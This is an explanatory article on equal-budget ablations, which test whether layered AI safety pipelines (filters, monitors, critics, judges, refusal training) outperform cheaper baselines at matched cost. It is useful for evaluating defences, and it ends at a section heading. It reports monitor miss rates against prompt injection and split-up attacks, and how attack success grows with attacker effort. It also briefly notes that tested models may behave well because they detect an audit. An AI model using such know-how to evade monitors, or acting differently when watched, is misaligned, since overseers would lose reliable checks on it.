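# Equal-budget ablations: testing whether a complex AI safety system is worth its cost over simpler ones

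## What an equal-budget ablation compares

An ablation removes part of a system to find out what that part contributed. In an equal-budget ablation, the smaller system also gets the budget that the removed part used. The method is useful in AI safety because the systems that guard language models now have many parts. A developer may put a filter in front of the model, a second model behind it to check the answers, a third to critique the second's judgments, and a person at the end. A safety system like this, with several components acting on the same request or output, is called a pipeline, and the simpler system it is compared with is the baseline. The pipeline usually costs more to run, so when it also scores higher, the difference may come from the design or from the extra spending.

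*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a pipeline that decides whether a model's answer to a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safety training) is harmful. The pipeline screens out obvious refusals, picks the five safety aspects most relevant to the case and strips noise from the answer. A critic model then argues that the answer is unsafe, and another model defends it. After up to three rounds, a judge model reads the exchange and gives the verdict. The table shows how well some variants, all using the open model Qwen3-14B, agreed with human labels. Agreement is measured by kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

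| Variant | Agreement with humans (kappa) | Cost of 10,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline, three rounds of debate | 0.733 | $4.13 |
| Five rounds | 0.722 | $4.66 |
| One round | 0.696 | $2.87 |
| No debate | 0.571 | $1.24 |
| No debate and no preparatory steps | 0.520 | $0.60 |

Removing the debate lowers agreement by 0.16 and cuts the cost by 70%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the debate brings out evidence that a single pass misses, and they may well be right. But the $4.13 spent on the full system would also pay for three runs of the no-debate judge, with the scores averaged, or six runs of the stripped-down one, and the ablation includes neither. So we can't tell from these numbers whether the debate itself helped or whether any sensible use of three times the money would have done as well. JailJudge, a rival multi-agent judge, cost $4.30 on the same model and reached an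 agreement of only 0.555, so higher spending alone does not guarantee high agreement. But JailJudge is also an elaborate pipeline, so its result doesn't show how well a simple judge would do with the same budget.

### Components and error rates

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor as a second system that reads an interaction and flags anything harmful. The simplest monitors are filters. An input filter reads what goes into the model, an output filter reads what comes out, and either can block the exchange. Other monitors follow an agent, which is a model that runs in a loop and uses tools such as e-mail or a web browser. Many monitors are language models themselves, so each check they make requires at least one model call.

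A probe adds almost no computation because it is a small classifier that reads the protected model's activations, the numbers that the model already computes while it produces an answer. *PGuard* (2026) similarly distinguishes native guardrails, which take their signal from the protected model, from external ones, which run a separate safety model over the query and the response.

A critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's output. A judge is a model that gives the verdict, either alone or after a critic has presented the faults it found. Because human reviewers' time is scarce, they usually come last and see only the cases that the automatic components send them.

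Safety systems make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the system fails to catch, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags or refuses. A monitor typically gives a suspicion score, and the operator chooses a threshold. Lowering the threshold cuts misses but raises false alarms, so a miss rate means little without the matching false-alarm rate. Pramod and colleagues allow 10% false alarms because they reason that an operator can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small fraction of harmless traffic. One of their monitors missed only 4.4% of the attacks in which a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, but it could not meet the 10% limit against prompt injection, where a hidden instruction in something like an e-mail hijacks the agent. No threshold kept its false alarms there below 63%.

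Their results also show how much the comparison depends on the choice of baseline. With the open model Gemma 4 26B as the monitor, a single call that read only the agent's current message missed 21.6% of the split-up attacks and 18.5% of the prompt injections. A two-call design, in which one call copies out passages from the conversation and the other scores them, missed 6.8% and 0.5%. A single call that read the whole conversation and was told to rate the agent's latest action missed 5.7% and 0.3%. Most of the apparent gain from the second call therefore seems to come from reading more of the conversation, although the two-call design did time its first flag better on split-up attacks (and worse on injections). Counting calls is only a rough way to measure a budget, because a call that reads the whole conversation uses more tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill, and so costs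 more.

### Three comparisons and the questions they answer

Let *f* stand for whatever the experimenter measures, for example the share of harmful cases that a system catches at a 10% false-alarm rate.

The plainest comparison sets the pipeline against a cheap baseline, each at its own price:

*f*(pipeline) − *f*(cheap baseline)

Comparing the expensive system with the cheap one shows how much safety an operator gains by switching to the expensive one. If those are the only two options, the operator needs only this difference and the two prices to choose between them. But the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the design and how much from the extra spending, because the systems differ in both.

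A removal ablation takes out one component and leaves everything else alone:

removal effect = *f*(all components) − *f*(all but one)

Removing components one at a time tests whether each is necessary for the performance of the whole system. *AIRA_2* (2026), a study of agents that carry out AI research, uses this design for that reason, which is the usual one. The weakness is that the reduced system is also cheaper to run. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), the experimenters removed a private scratchpad from a pipeline that solves visual puzzles, and the success rate fell by about 6 percentage points from 57.5%, well outside the noise. The scratchpad had both given the model more tokens to deliberate with and kept the deliberation separate from the answer, and the experimenters note that the test cannot show which of these explains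 the drop.

An equal-budget ablation returns the savings to the reduced system:

equal-budget effect = *f*(all components) − *f*(best system without the component, at the same total cost)

An equal-budget ablation tests whether the component is a better use of its budget than simple alternatives. The reduced system might use that budget to sample the same model several times, run a larger model once, or read more context. In practice, the component is compared with the best alternative that the experimenter thought of and tuned properly, so a careless choice of alternatives makes the component look better than it is.

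A component can pass the removal ablation and fail the equal-budget one. Suppose a monitor and a critic each cost one cent per request. Together they catch 90 of 100 harmful cases, and the monitor alone catches 84, so the removal effect is 6. If the critic's cent instead buys a second, independent call to the monitor, and averaging the two monitor scores catches 91 cases, the equal-budget effect is −1. The critic improves on the monitor alone, but an operator with two cents to spend per request should buy the second monitor call.

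Measurement noise aside, a component's equal-budget effect can't be larger than its removal effect. The savings from removing the component can be left unspent, which gives exactly the system tested in the removal ablation, so the best alternative is at least as good as that system. This makes a removal ablation a reasonable first screen. A component with no removal effect needs no further test in that setting, but one with a large effect still has to be compared with other ways to spend its budget.

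Some components still improve results when the simpler alternative gets the same hardware. *AIRA_2* compares eight graphics processors (GPUs) that share discoveries during a search with eight that work separately and submit their best result. The separate GPUs levelled off sooner than a single GPU but at the same performance, while the GPUs that shared discoveries reached a higher level.

Extra calls do not always help, either. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested self-consistency, which means sampling one model several times on the same question and taking the most common answer. Across 24 pairings of a model with a deployment condition, the average change was under half a percentage point on every measure. Attributing an unexplained gain to "just more calls" therefore also needs a test. Compute-matched studies of reasoning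 and agent tasks have had mixed results. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports no advantage for multi-agent structure, while *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports that teams keep improving for longer than independent agents.

Studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. *PACE* (2026) sorts nine multi-agent studies by whether they compared against a single answer, repeated samples, a system with a matched budget or a whole cost curve. Each comparison answers a different question. Another possible baseline is a placebo, which *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) used to test controllers that advise an agent while it works. The placebo controller gave random advice at the same moments, and it matched the success rate of every informed controller without the added cost. If the only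 baseline had been an agent with no controller, the informed controllers would just have looked somewhat expensive. The placebo showed that the added cost came from their choices, not from interrupting the agent.

With all the measurements, an experimenter can split the gap between pipeline and baseline into two parts. The budget effect is what the baseline gains from the larger budget alone, and the architecture effect is the gap that remains when both have the same budget.

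### From coding agents to cost-controlled evaluation

Much of the current concern with cost goes back to a study of programming agents. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, re-ran three well-known agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The agents, named LDB, LATS and Reflexion, wrote code, ran it against example tests, and on failure debugged it, searched for alternative solutions or "reflected" before trying again. Against them the study set three very simple strategies:

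- Retry calls the same model again, up to five times in all, until the code passes the example tests.
- Warming does the same but gradually raises the temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more random.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

Warming with GPT-4 solved 93.2% of the problems for $2.45. LDB with GPT-4 solved 93.3% for $6.36, and LATS with GPT-4 solved 88.0% for $134.50. Among the cheaper options, escalation solved 85.0% for $0.27, while LDB with GPT-3.5 solved 80.2% for $0.63. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper proposing an agent for HumanEval that had tried any of the three strategies as a baseline. They concluded that the field had credited planning and reflection with gains that plain repetition could produce. They would control for cost even in research where expense is not a concern, because retrying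 can raise accuracy without any new idea.

They left open whether elaborate designs pay off on harder programming tasks. The result also may not transfer directly to safety, because HumanEval supplies example tests, and the retry strategy can stop once a solution passes them. A monitor has no such test for whether a request was harmful. Its nearest equivalent to retrying is to score the same case several times and average the scores, which is weaker. Safety comparisons still need a baseline with a budget to spend.

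Much of the same group has since built the accounting into shared software. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, with 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. The software logs every model call, adds up tokens and dollars, and plots accuracy against cost. The plot shows the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on both cost and accuracy. The frontier includes the straight lines between neighbouring systems, because an operator can split traffic between them.

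The most expensive run lay on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. In 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark, a higher reasoning setting left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. On one web-navigation benchmark, two agents finished two percentage points apart, although one cost $171 and the other $1,577. They used different models as well as different scaffolds (the prompts, tools and control logic around a model), so comparing them cannot isolate the scaffold's effect. Comparisons on the same model are cleaner. In those, specialised scaffolds beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 runs on one benchmark and 11 of 12 on another, but they usually cost more.

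The results also depend on whether resource use is measured in dollars or tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in one of eight benchmarks with dollars on the axis and in three with tokens. Prices change quickly, and the price of OpenAI's o3 has fallen by 80% since its release.

The leaderboard reports costs without equalising them, so readers have to find systems of similar cost on the plot. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests agents on offensive and defensive security tasks, sets a dollar cap on each run. The agent does not know about the cap, and the experimenters calculate the success rate at every level of spending from zero up to it.

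Research on defences for agents has some way to go before it can make such comparisons. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, examined 92 papers that propose or evaluate a defence and sorted them by what they report:

| What the paper reports | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Security, usefulness, tokens and delay | 18 | 19.6% |
| Security and computing cost | 15 | 16.3% |
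| Security and usefulness | 23 | 25.0% |
| Cost only in qualitative or theoretical terms | 36 | 39.1% |

These counts come from the survey's revised edition, which covers 274 papers. On a generous reading, 33 of the 92 defence papers quantify how much computing the defence needs. This gap matters because the most common strategy, used in 49 of the 92, is monitoring with a second language model, which Shahriar and colleagues single out as slow and expensive.

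An equal-budget test requires more than published cost figures. The overheads in the survey range from about 0.06 milliseconds for a filter to about 30 minutes and 440,000 tokens for a forensic system called PROVSEEK. The figures come from different tasks and hardware, and Shahriar and colleagues warn against using them to rank the defences.

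## How to set up the comparison

The design should start from the decision the test will inform, because that decision determines which outcome to measure and which costs to count. For example, hospitals have to remove names and other identifying details from clinical notes before sharing them. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) compares a single pass by a language model, at $0.009 per note, with a pipeline in which a stronger model audits the first one's work, at about six times the price. No pipeline in the study beat a single pass on F1, a score that combines recall (the share of identifiers found) with precision (the share of removals that are correct). The experimenters conclude that the added cost makes sense only when recall is the sole priority or the aim is to find mistakes in the reference labels. A hospital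 that publishes its notes might well put recall first, while one that keeps them in-house might not, so the same results can support opposite choices.

A testable question includes the options, the limits and the outcome to measure. "Is a critic worth having?" is too vague. "Should this chat service add a critic behind its monitor, given at most one cent and one second per request?" includes the options and the limits, but it still needs an outcome, such as the share of attacks caught when reviewers can look at no more than 0.5% of the traffic.

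### What to hold equal

The budget should limit whichever resource the operator would run out of first. For a live chat filter, which has to answer quickly, that is response time. For an overnight scan of stored conversations, delay hardly matters, so the limit is money. If people review the flagged cases, the limit may be the reviewers' time, and for a small team it may be engineers' time. Systems with equal budgets for one resource may still use different amounts of the others.

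| Resource held equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Tokens | Size and price of the models, the mix of input and output, delay |
| Arithmetic operations | Time spent moving data through memory, idle hardware, price |
| Money | Delay, the computation behind each dollar, later price changes |
| Delay | Total computation, because calls can run side by side |
| Reviewer minutes | Difficulty of the cases, reviewers' skill and preparation, computing cost |
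| Engineering weeks | Running cost, the engineers' experience, work already built into bought components |

The choice of budget measure can change the baseline's allowance a lot. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) compares a single agent with a team of agents. The team made 1.70 times as many model calls, read 1.56 times as many input tokens and wrote 1.90 times as many output tokens. It cost 2.02 times as much but took only 1.31 times as long, because its agents ran at the same time. Matching the two systems on time would let the single agent run 31% longer, while matching them on money would let it spend about twice as much.

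Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, write the money budget as

cost = α₁*n*ᵢ + α₂*n*ₒ

where *n*ᵢ and *n*ₒ are the numbers of input and output tokens and the α's are the provider's prices for them. A plain token budget, *n*ᵢ + *n*ₒ, ranks systems in the same way only if the two prices are equal. Wang and colleagues also count calls, which an experimenter can fix before the run. In their tests, a debate with six agents and three rounds took 18 calls and self-consistency took 20. The calls nearly match and the tokens don't, because from the second round on every debater also reads what the others wrote. In the de-identification study the mismatch was in price. The audited pipeline made two calls instead of one, and it cost six times as much because the auditing model was more expensive.

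The number of calls or tokens a system uses is a poor predictor of its delay. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a team of agents made more calls than a single agent of the same model size but answered in 7.9 seconds instead of 21.8, partly because its prompts stayed short. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), multi-agent runs used about half the tokens of single-agent runs (63,000 against 121,000) but averaged 203 seconds, longer than any single-agent group. Those multi-agent runs had different tasks from the single-agent runs, so the figures don't show which design is faster.

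Counts of arithmetic operations also leave out the time a GPU needs to move a model's weights from memory to its computing cores. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* and estimate running time from both the operations and the transfers.

Comparisons that budget human time usually go wrong by leaving out preparation. In *AblateCell*, Xia, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a software agent that reproduces published biology models and then ablates them. Six human experts did the same work with a limit of two hours per task. The agent's end-to-end success rate was 88.9% and the experts' was 59.0%. But the agent could consult a knowledge base that its developers had built beforehand, while the experts' only documentation was the code repository. Without the knowledge base, the agent's success rate fell to 70.2%. So about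 19 points of its 30-point lead depended on preparation that the two-hour limit didn't cover.

Safety training happens before deployment and needs its own unit of measurement. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, count the forward and backward passes in each weight update. A forward pass runs the model on a batch of examples, and a backward pass calculates how each weight should change. Their method trains a model to refuse harmful requests through several independent internal pathways, so an attack that suppresses one doesn't disable refusal altogether. They compare it with four other training defences on five models and six attacks.

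| Training defence | Forward passes per update | Backward passes per update | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented refusal training | 1 | 1 | 11.11% |
| DeepRefusal | 1 | 1 | 3.25% |
| Coalson and Hong's method | about 2 | about 2 | 1.64% |
| LAT | 11 | 11 | 2.08% |
| CAT | 11 | 11 | 4.53% |

LAT and CAT need 11 passes per update because they search for a new internal attack as they train. Passes per update are easy to compare across models and hardware, but they leave out the number of updates, the batch size and any work done between updates. Coalson and Hong's method trains for up to ten rounds, looks for a new refusal pathway in each, and then tests every saved version against attacks to choose the best. For the baselines, Coalson and Hong used officially released models where these existed. A full budget would multiply the passes by the number of updates and add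 the compute used for search and selection. The defences that need less compute could then use the difference for more data or longer training. The table doesn't include that test, but it does show that more passes per update don't guarantee a better defence, since CAT did worse than DeepRefusal despite using 11 times as many.

### Retries, idle parts and local hardware

An experimenter should count what a system actually spent, which can be far from what its design implies. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a pipeline for visual puzzles that generates up to 29 candidate answers and then uses three judge calls to choose among them. It cost $19.69 per task on the public puzzles and $38.99 on the hidden ones used for the official score. Land thinks failed calls are the likely cause of the difference. Even in the cheaper run, only 2,216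 of 14,106 calls to GPT-5.2 succeeded, and the rest ran into rate limits, timeouts and server errors. A pipeline that makes many calls has more chances to fail than a baseline that makes one, so leaving out retries favours the pipeline. Retries should also be listed separately, because temporary problems at the provider are not part of the design.

Some components run only on certain cases. Land's pipeline stops early if its first candidates agree, and it cost only $11.40 per task on an older, easier set of puzzles. Similarly, a cascade uses a cheap classifier to pass suspicious cases to a more expensive one. Its average cost should be measured on realistic traffic, which is nearly all harmless. A test set that is half attacks would make the cascade look much more expensive than it will be in use.

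Idle components cost money too. If a guard model runs on a GPU rented at $2 an hour, each check costs 0.2 cents at 1,000 requests an hour and 2 cents at 100. An operator who owns the GPU pays no rent but could have used it to run extra monitor calls for the baseline, so the market rent is a reasonable price to enter. On-call reviewers with nothing to review belong in the count for the same reason.

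Removing a component sometimes increases a system's resource use. When Xia and colleagues removed their agent's planning component, the bill for model calls rose from $6.30 to $9.80 because the agent resorted to trial and error. *NetAgent* (2026), a system that detects attacks in network traffic, executed 3.8 times as much code without its failure recovery. Reduced systems like these must cut back to fit the budget. The rule that a component's equal-budget effect can't be larger than its removal effect assumes that removal frees up some budget. Where it doesn't, the equal-budget effect may be larger.

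### Giving the baseline its budget

Wang and colleagues count a new strategy as effective only if it beats a baseline with an equivalent budget. But some ways of spending that budget are bad. Wunderlich and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on hard multiple-choice questions. A single answer with step-by-step reasoning was right 64.3% of the time. Self-refinement, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer, cost more and did worse. Self-consistency reached 68.7%. Mixture-of-agents, in which several calls propose answers and later calls read and merge them, did best at 71.4%. An experimenter who used self-refinement as the only baseline would have credited the multi-agent design with more than its 7.1-point gain over a single answer.

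The baseline at budget *B* should therefore be the best simple system that fits within *B*, even if it doesn't use the whole budget. Self-consistency, for example, did best with ten samples, although the comparison allowed about 20 times the budget of a single answer. For a monitor, the candidates should include a better prompt, extra calls, a larger model and more context, each tuned as much as the pipeline. The larger model is worth testing seriously, since Wunderlich and colleagues found that one call to a large model can be more efficient than many calls to a small one. The experimenter should pick the winner on development cases and then test it on fresh ones, because otherwise the best of ten baselines will look good partly by luck.

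Each reduced variant then gets the budget that the removed part used. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) does this for automated audits, in which one model, the auditor, plays out an invented scenario with the model under test and looks for misbehaviour. Models often notice that they are in a test, so Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor draft several versions of its next action before each turn. The auditor revises these drafts on advice from a copy of the tested model, which also picks the most realistic version. This takes a lot of compute. For the equal-budget baseline, they dropped the extra step and raised the auditor's limit from 30 turns to 235. They also let the auditor go back and try other branches, and stopped it from finishing early so that it used the turns.

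The result depended on which outcome Ahlqvist and colleagues measured. They measured realism by how often the tested model ranked an audit as more realistic than a record of real use. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the tested model, the revised audits won 28% of these comparisons, and the most realistic branch of the long audits won 18%. But the long audits turned up more worrying behaviour when they used each audit's worst branch. An auditor who mainly wants to find misbehaviour should spend the budget on more turns, and one who worries that the model is behaving well because it is being tested should spend it on revisions.

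Two details of this baseline are worth copying. First, a long audit produces many branches, and Ahlqvist and colleagues used one set of real conversations to pick the most realistic branch and another set to score it. Using the same set for both would have inflated the score. Second, they also scored the same audits for worrying behaviour, which revealed the trade-off. However, a limit on turns matches cost only approximately, and token limits set through a provider's interface can also be loose, so a report of such a test should give the actual cost of each system.

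### False alarms, test cases and attackers

A safety system can always miss fewer harmful requests by flagging more requests overall. In one of Coalson and Hong's tests, on the model Granite-4.1-8B, the rival defence DeepRefusal had a lower attack success rate than their method, 0.7% against 1.9%. But the model trained with DeepRefusal also refused 62% of 50 harmless prompts that sound harmful, while the model trained with their method answered all of them. Someone comparing only the attack success rates would have chosen DeepRefusal.

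Systems that give a suspicion score should be compared at the same false-alarm rate, which means setting each system's threshold on a separate sample of harmless traffic before counting misses. Every variant needs its own threshold. The average of three scores varies less than a single score, so a threshold that suits one call will usually be wrong for three. A model trained to refuse has no threshold, but its training often has a setting with a similar effect. When Coalson and Hong trained Gemma2-2B, raising the weight given to normal behaviour on harmless prompts from 0 to 2 increased the share of harmless prompts answered from 40.8% to 94.5% and the attack success rate from 0.1% to 1.8%. Two trained defences can be compared fairly by training each at several weights and comparing the versions that refuse harmless prompts equally often.

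All systems should run on the same cases. Jarmak (2026) explains in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a hard case tends to be hard for every system, so comparing results case by case removes much of the noise. The cases also have to be hard enough to reveal differences between systems. In *AURA* (2026), removing components from an assistant made no visible difference on routine actions such as sleeping at home at 6 a.m., which pass almost any check. On a harder set of factual questions, the same system scored 0.64 and a plain model 0.07. Difficulty also affects how much a bigger budget helps. In tests by Wunderlich and colleagues, 15 to 20 times the compute added 2.2 points on easy questions and 9.0 on hard ones.

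"The same cases" needs some interpretation when the attacker adapts. Three of the six attacks that Coalson and Hong used search for a wording that works against the particular model, so the final prompts differ between defences. The experimenter can still hold the underlying harmful requests and the attacker's effort equal, but must choose how much effort to allow, and that choice can change the gap between defences. One further attack tries random variations of a prompt until one succeeds. Against Llama2-7B, it succeeded on 9.6% of requests with LAT and 8.4% with Coalson and Hong's method after 1,200 tries. After 7,200 tries, the figures were 20.0% and 14.0%, so the gap grew from about one percentage point to six.

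### Several budgets and a threshold set in advance

A test at one budget can easily mislead. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, six-agent debate and self-consistency are identical for the first six calls because the debaters begin by answering independently, so any difference can appear only at larger budgets. Wunderlich and colleagues ran 34 configurations and found that self-consistency levelled off at around ten samples while mixture-of-agents kept improving. A sensible minimum is three budgets: the baseline's usual budget, the pipeline's budget, and one above the pipeline's to check whether the baseline has levelled off.

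*AgentBalance* (2025) reports performance at four levels of token cost and, separately, at four levels of delay. It also reports the area under each curve as a one-number summary of each system. This is useful for ranking methods in general, but it gives weight to budgets that a particular operator would never choose. Jarmak comes closer to a real decision by drawing the frontier of cost and accuracy, marking a maximum acceptable cost and a minimum acceptable accuracy, and considering only the systems that satisfy both.

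Before running any tests, the experimenter should also write down the smallest worthwhile gain, the improvement below which the operator would rather keep the simple system. For example, Xia and colleagues decided that a component was critical if removing it changed the main score by at least 5%. For a safety system, the number of attacks stopped is a more natural measure. If a service sees 200 attacks a month, a gain of one percentage point means stopping two more of them. Whether that justifies maintaining two extra components depends on how much harm an attack does. The experimenter should set this threshold in advance because it is hard to choose honestly once the results are in, and because it determines how many test cases the experiment needs.

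### Splitting the gain

Let *f*(*X*, *m*) be the share of attacks that system *X* catches with a budget of *m*. The pipeline *P* costs *B*, and the simple system *S* normally costs a smaller amount, *b*. An operator who replaces one with the other gains *f*(*P*, *B*) − *f*(*S*, *b*). Adding and subtracting *f*(*S*, *B*), the result of the simple system with the larger budget, splits the gain in two:

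*f*(*P*, *B*) − *f*(*S*, *b*) = [*f*(*P*, *B*) − *f*(*S*, *B*)] + [*f*(*S*, *B*) − *f*(*S*, *b*)]

The first bracket is the architecture effect and the second is the budget effect.

Here is an invented example. One monitor call costs 1 unit and misses 12% of attacks. A pipeline costs 3 units and misses 6%. Three monitor calls with averaged scores also cost 3 units and miss 7%. The thresholds are set so that each system flags 0.5% of all traffic. (When attacks are rare, almost everything flagged is a false alarm, so this nearly fixes the false-alarm rate as well.) In shares caught, the split is

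94 − 88 = (94 − 93) + (93 − 88) = 1 + 5

Of the six points gained, five come from the larger budget and one comes from the architecture. An operator with 3 units to spend can therefore get most of the improvement by calling the existing monitor three times, without building anything new. Comparing the pipeline only with a single call would correctly show that the pipeline halves the misses, but it would not show this option. The pipeline would be worth choosing if the operator had set the smallest worthwhile gain at half a point, but not at two points. Even at half a point, the test would have to be large enough to distinguish a 6% miss rate from 7%.

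The split depends on the budget at which the two designs are compared. The formula uses the larger budget. One could also shrink the pipeline to fit the smaller budget, for instance by using smaller models, and call *f*(*P*, *b*) − *f*(*S*, *b*) the architecture effect. The two versions agree only if the extra budget helps both designs equally. Many pipelines can't run on the baseline's budget, so the larger budget is the practical choice.

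The figures from Wunderlich and colleagues provide a real example, though for reasoning questions rather than safety. Mixture-of-agents scored 7.1 points higher than a single answer, and self-consistency scored 4.4 points higher. The budget effect was therefore 4.4 points, and the architecture effect was the remaining 2.7.

In other cases, the budget explains almost none of the difference in scores. *ClinicalAgents* (2026) compares a team of agents that makes clinical decisions with self-consistency voting on the same model, GPT-5.2. Going from three samples to seven raised the baseline's score by 0.0010 for 2.4 times the cost. The team scored 0.5107, which was 0.0524 above the seven-sample baseline, with about 22% of that baseline's tokens, so extra spending can't explain its lead. Spending the baseline's budget on something other than voting might still have raised its score more.

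### Which combinations to run

A pipeline with *k* components has 2ᵏ possible versions, including the one with no components, and few experimenters can run them all. The usual shortcut is leave-one-out, which tests the full pipeline with a single component removed, repeating this for each component. Add-one-in tests each component by itself on the bare system. A factorial design tests combinations of components. The designs differ in what they reveal about interactions, where the value of one component depends on whether another is present.

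| Design | Versions to run | With four components | Interactions it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | *k* + 1 | 5 | None |
| Add-one-in | *k* + 1 | 5 | None |
| Leave-one-out and add-one-in | 2*k* + 2 | 10 | That a component depends on others, but not on which |
| Half factorial | 2ᵏ⁻¹ | 8 | Between pairs, but two pairs at a time |
| Full factorial | 2ᵏ | 16 | All |

With two components A and B, leave-one-out values A at *f*(AB) − *f*(B), and add-one-in values it at *f*(A) − *f*(neither). The difference between the two values is the interaction:

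*f*(AB) − *f*(A) − *f*(B) + *f*(neither)

A negative interaction means the components overlap. If two monitors catch the same attacks, each will look useless in a leave-one-out test because the other still catches them, and an operator who believed both results would remove both monitors. When the interaction is positive, the components depend on each other. For example, a critic adds nothing without a judge to use its criticism, so an add-one-in test would reject it.

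*NetAgent* contains an example of a large overlap of this kind. Removing the system's knowledge base about attacks lowered F1 by 5.39 points when the trained classifiers were present and by 68.94 points in a setting without them. A leave-one-out test of the full system would show only the smaller drop.

*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) uses a half factorial to test four aids for a coding agent. The experimenters ran eight of the 16 combinations, switching the fourth aid on or off according to the other three. This keeps the average effect of each aid separate from every interaction between two aids, but it doesn't keep those interactions separate from each other. If the aids are A to D, the design can't distinguish an interaction between A and B from one between C and D. Eight runs are enough to show that some pair interacts, and a few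 more can then identify the pair.

An experimenter who suspects that another part of the system compensates when one particular component is removed can test for this with fewer evaluations than a full factorial. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup parts inside a language model, which take over when the main part fails. It measures the effect of removing each candidate, first with the main part in place and then without it. Removing a backup has little effect when the main part is present and a large effect when it is absent. For *n* candidates this takes 2*n* + 2 evaluations, so ten candidates need 22, while a full factorial that includes the main part would need 2,048. The same procedure should work for the monitors in a pipeline.

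Equal budgets complicate a factorial design because each version leaves a different amount of the budget unused. One solution is to give every version the same total and use whatever is left for extra calls to the basic monitor. This tests each component against the monitor calls it displaces, which is the comparison the operator cares about.

### What the ablations themselves cost

Ablations of Land's puzzle pipeline would have been expensive. One full run cost about $2,400. Leaving out text, image and code candidates in turn would have taken three more runs, or about $7,200, and Land estimated that a full set of ablations would cost tens of thousands of dollars. Land therefore relied mainly on post-hoc analysis, reusing the records of the one run. The records contained every candidate answer, so it was easy to work out what a simple majority vote would have chosen. The judges solved seven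 more of the 167 puzzle instances than the vote did, and one more because they could write a new answer.

This removal ablation was free, but it isn't an equal-budget one. The judges cost $309 of the $2,390, and a majority vote costs nothing. That money would have bought about 15% more candidates to vote on, and Land lists the effect of more candidates among the ablations that were too expensive to run. Land also counted the instances that only one type of candidate had solved (two for text, six for image and seven for code, out of 130) and treated these as a lower bound on what each type contributes. That seems too generous, because a correct candidate helps only if the judges choose it, and in 17 instances they had a correct candidate and chose something else.

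For many safety pipelines, one run is enough to test every combination of components (the full factorial). If several monitors score each case independently, the experimenter can run all of them once on every case, including cases that a cascade would normally skip, and save the scores. The experimenter can then compute any combination's verdicts from those scores, setting a new threshold for each combination. This doesn't work if one component uses another's output. For example, to test a pipeline without its critic, the experimenter has to rerun any judge that read the critic's argument.

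Smaller runs also save compute. In *Budgeted LoRA* (2026), a study of how to train low-compute models to imitate larger ones, the experimenters ran most ablations on a fortieth of the full training data. They made an exception for the schedule that tightens the compute budget during training, because its behaviour depended strongly on the length of the run and they had found no reliable way to predict the full-length result from a short one. A component whose value changes with scale should be tested at the scale where it will operate.

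Xia and colleagues automated the choice of which ablations to run. Their agent treats each family of possible ablations as a slot machine with an unknown payout. An ablation *x* that changes the model's score by Δ earns

reward = |Δ| − λ × cost(*x*)

where the cost is in GPU-hours and λ is 0.01. The agent tries each family once, starting with those that its background knowledge marks as promising. After that it picks the family *a* with the highest value of

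μₐ + β √(ln(*T* + 1) / *n*ₐ)

Here μₐ is the family's average reward so far, *n*ₐ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and *T* is the total number of ablations run. The second term is large for families with few tries, so the agent keeps exploring. The factor β is higher in the first 30% of the rounds and lower in the last 30%, which shifts the agent from exploring to confirming what it has found. The agent runs at most five rounds with five candidates each.

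On three biology models, the agent found 93.3% of the five components that experts had judged most critical in each. A rule-based method found 40.0% and random selection 13.3%. The random figure is suspiciously low, because each model has between nine and 15 components, and picking five blindly should find about 44% of the right ones on average. Random selection did worse largely because only 36% of its proposed ablations ran. A fairer baseline is the same agent with uniform random choice in place of its selection formula, which found 53.3%. Its model calls cost about the same as the full agent's ($6.70 against $6.30), so this comparison is close to an equal-budget ablation, and the agent did far better with the formula.

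A method like this can produce a short list of safety pipeline components to test at equal budget. It can't replace that test, because the reward includes a penalty for the resources used in each ablation experiment but not for those needed to run the component itself.

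## Experiments that equalise reasoning compute

Most equal-budget experiments on language models come from research on reasoning. Reasoning questions have known answers, so an experimenter can easily score thousands of them and doesn't need to simulate an attacker. These experiments test teams of agents, meaning separate model calls that take one another's output as input. The teams contain critics, judges and debaters, much as a safety pipeline does. But their debaters are equals who revise their answers together, whereas debaters in oversight research argue before a weaker judge.

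### Early comparisons with self-consistency

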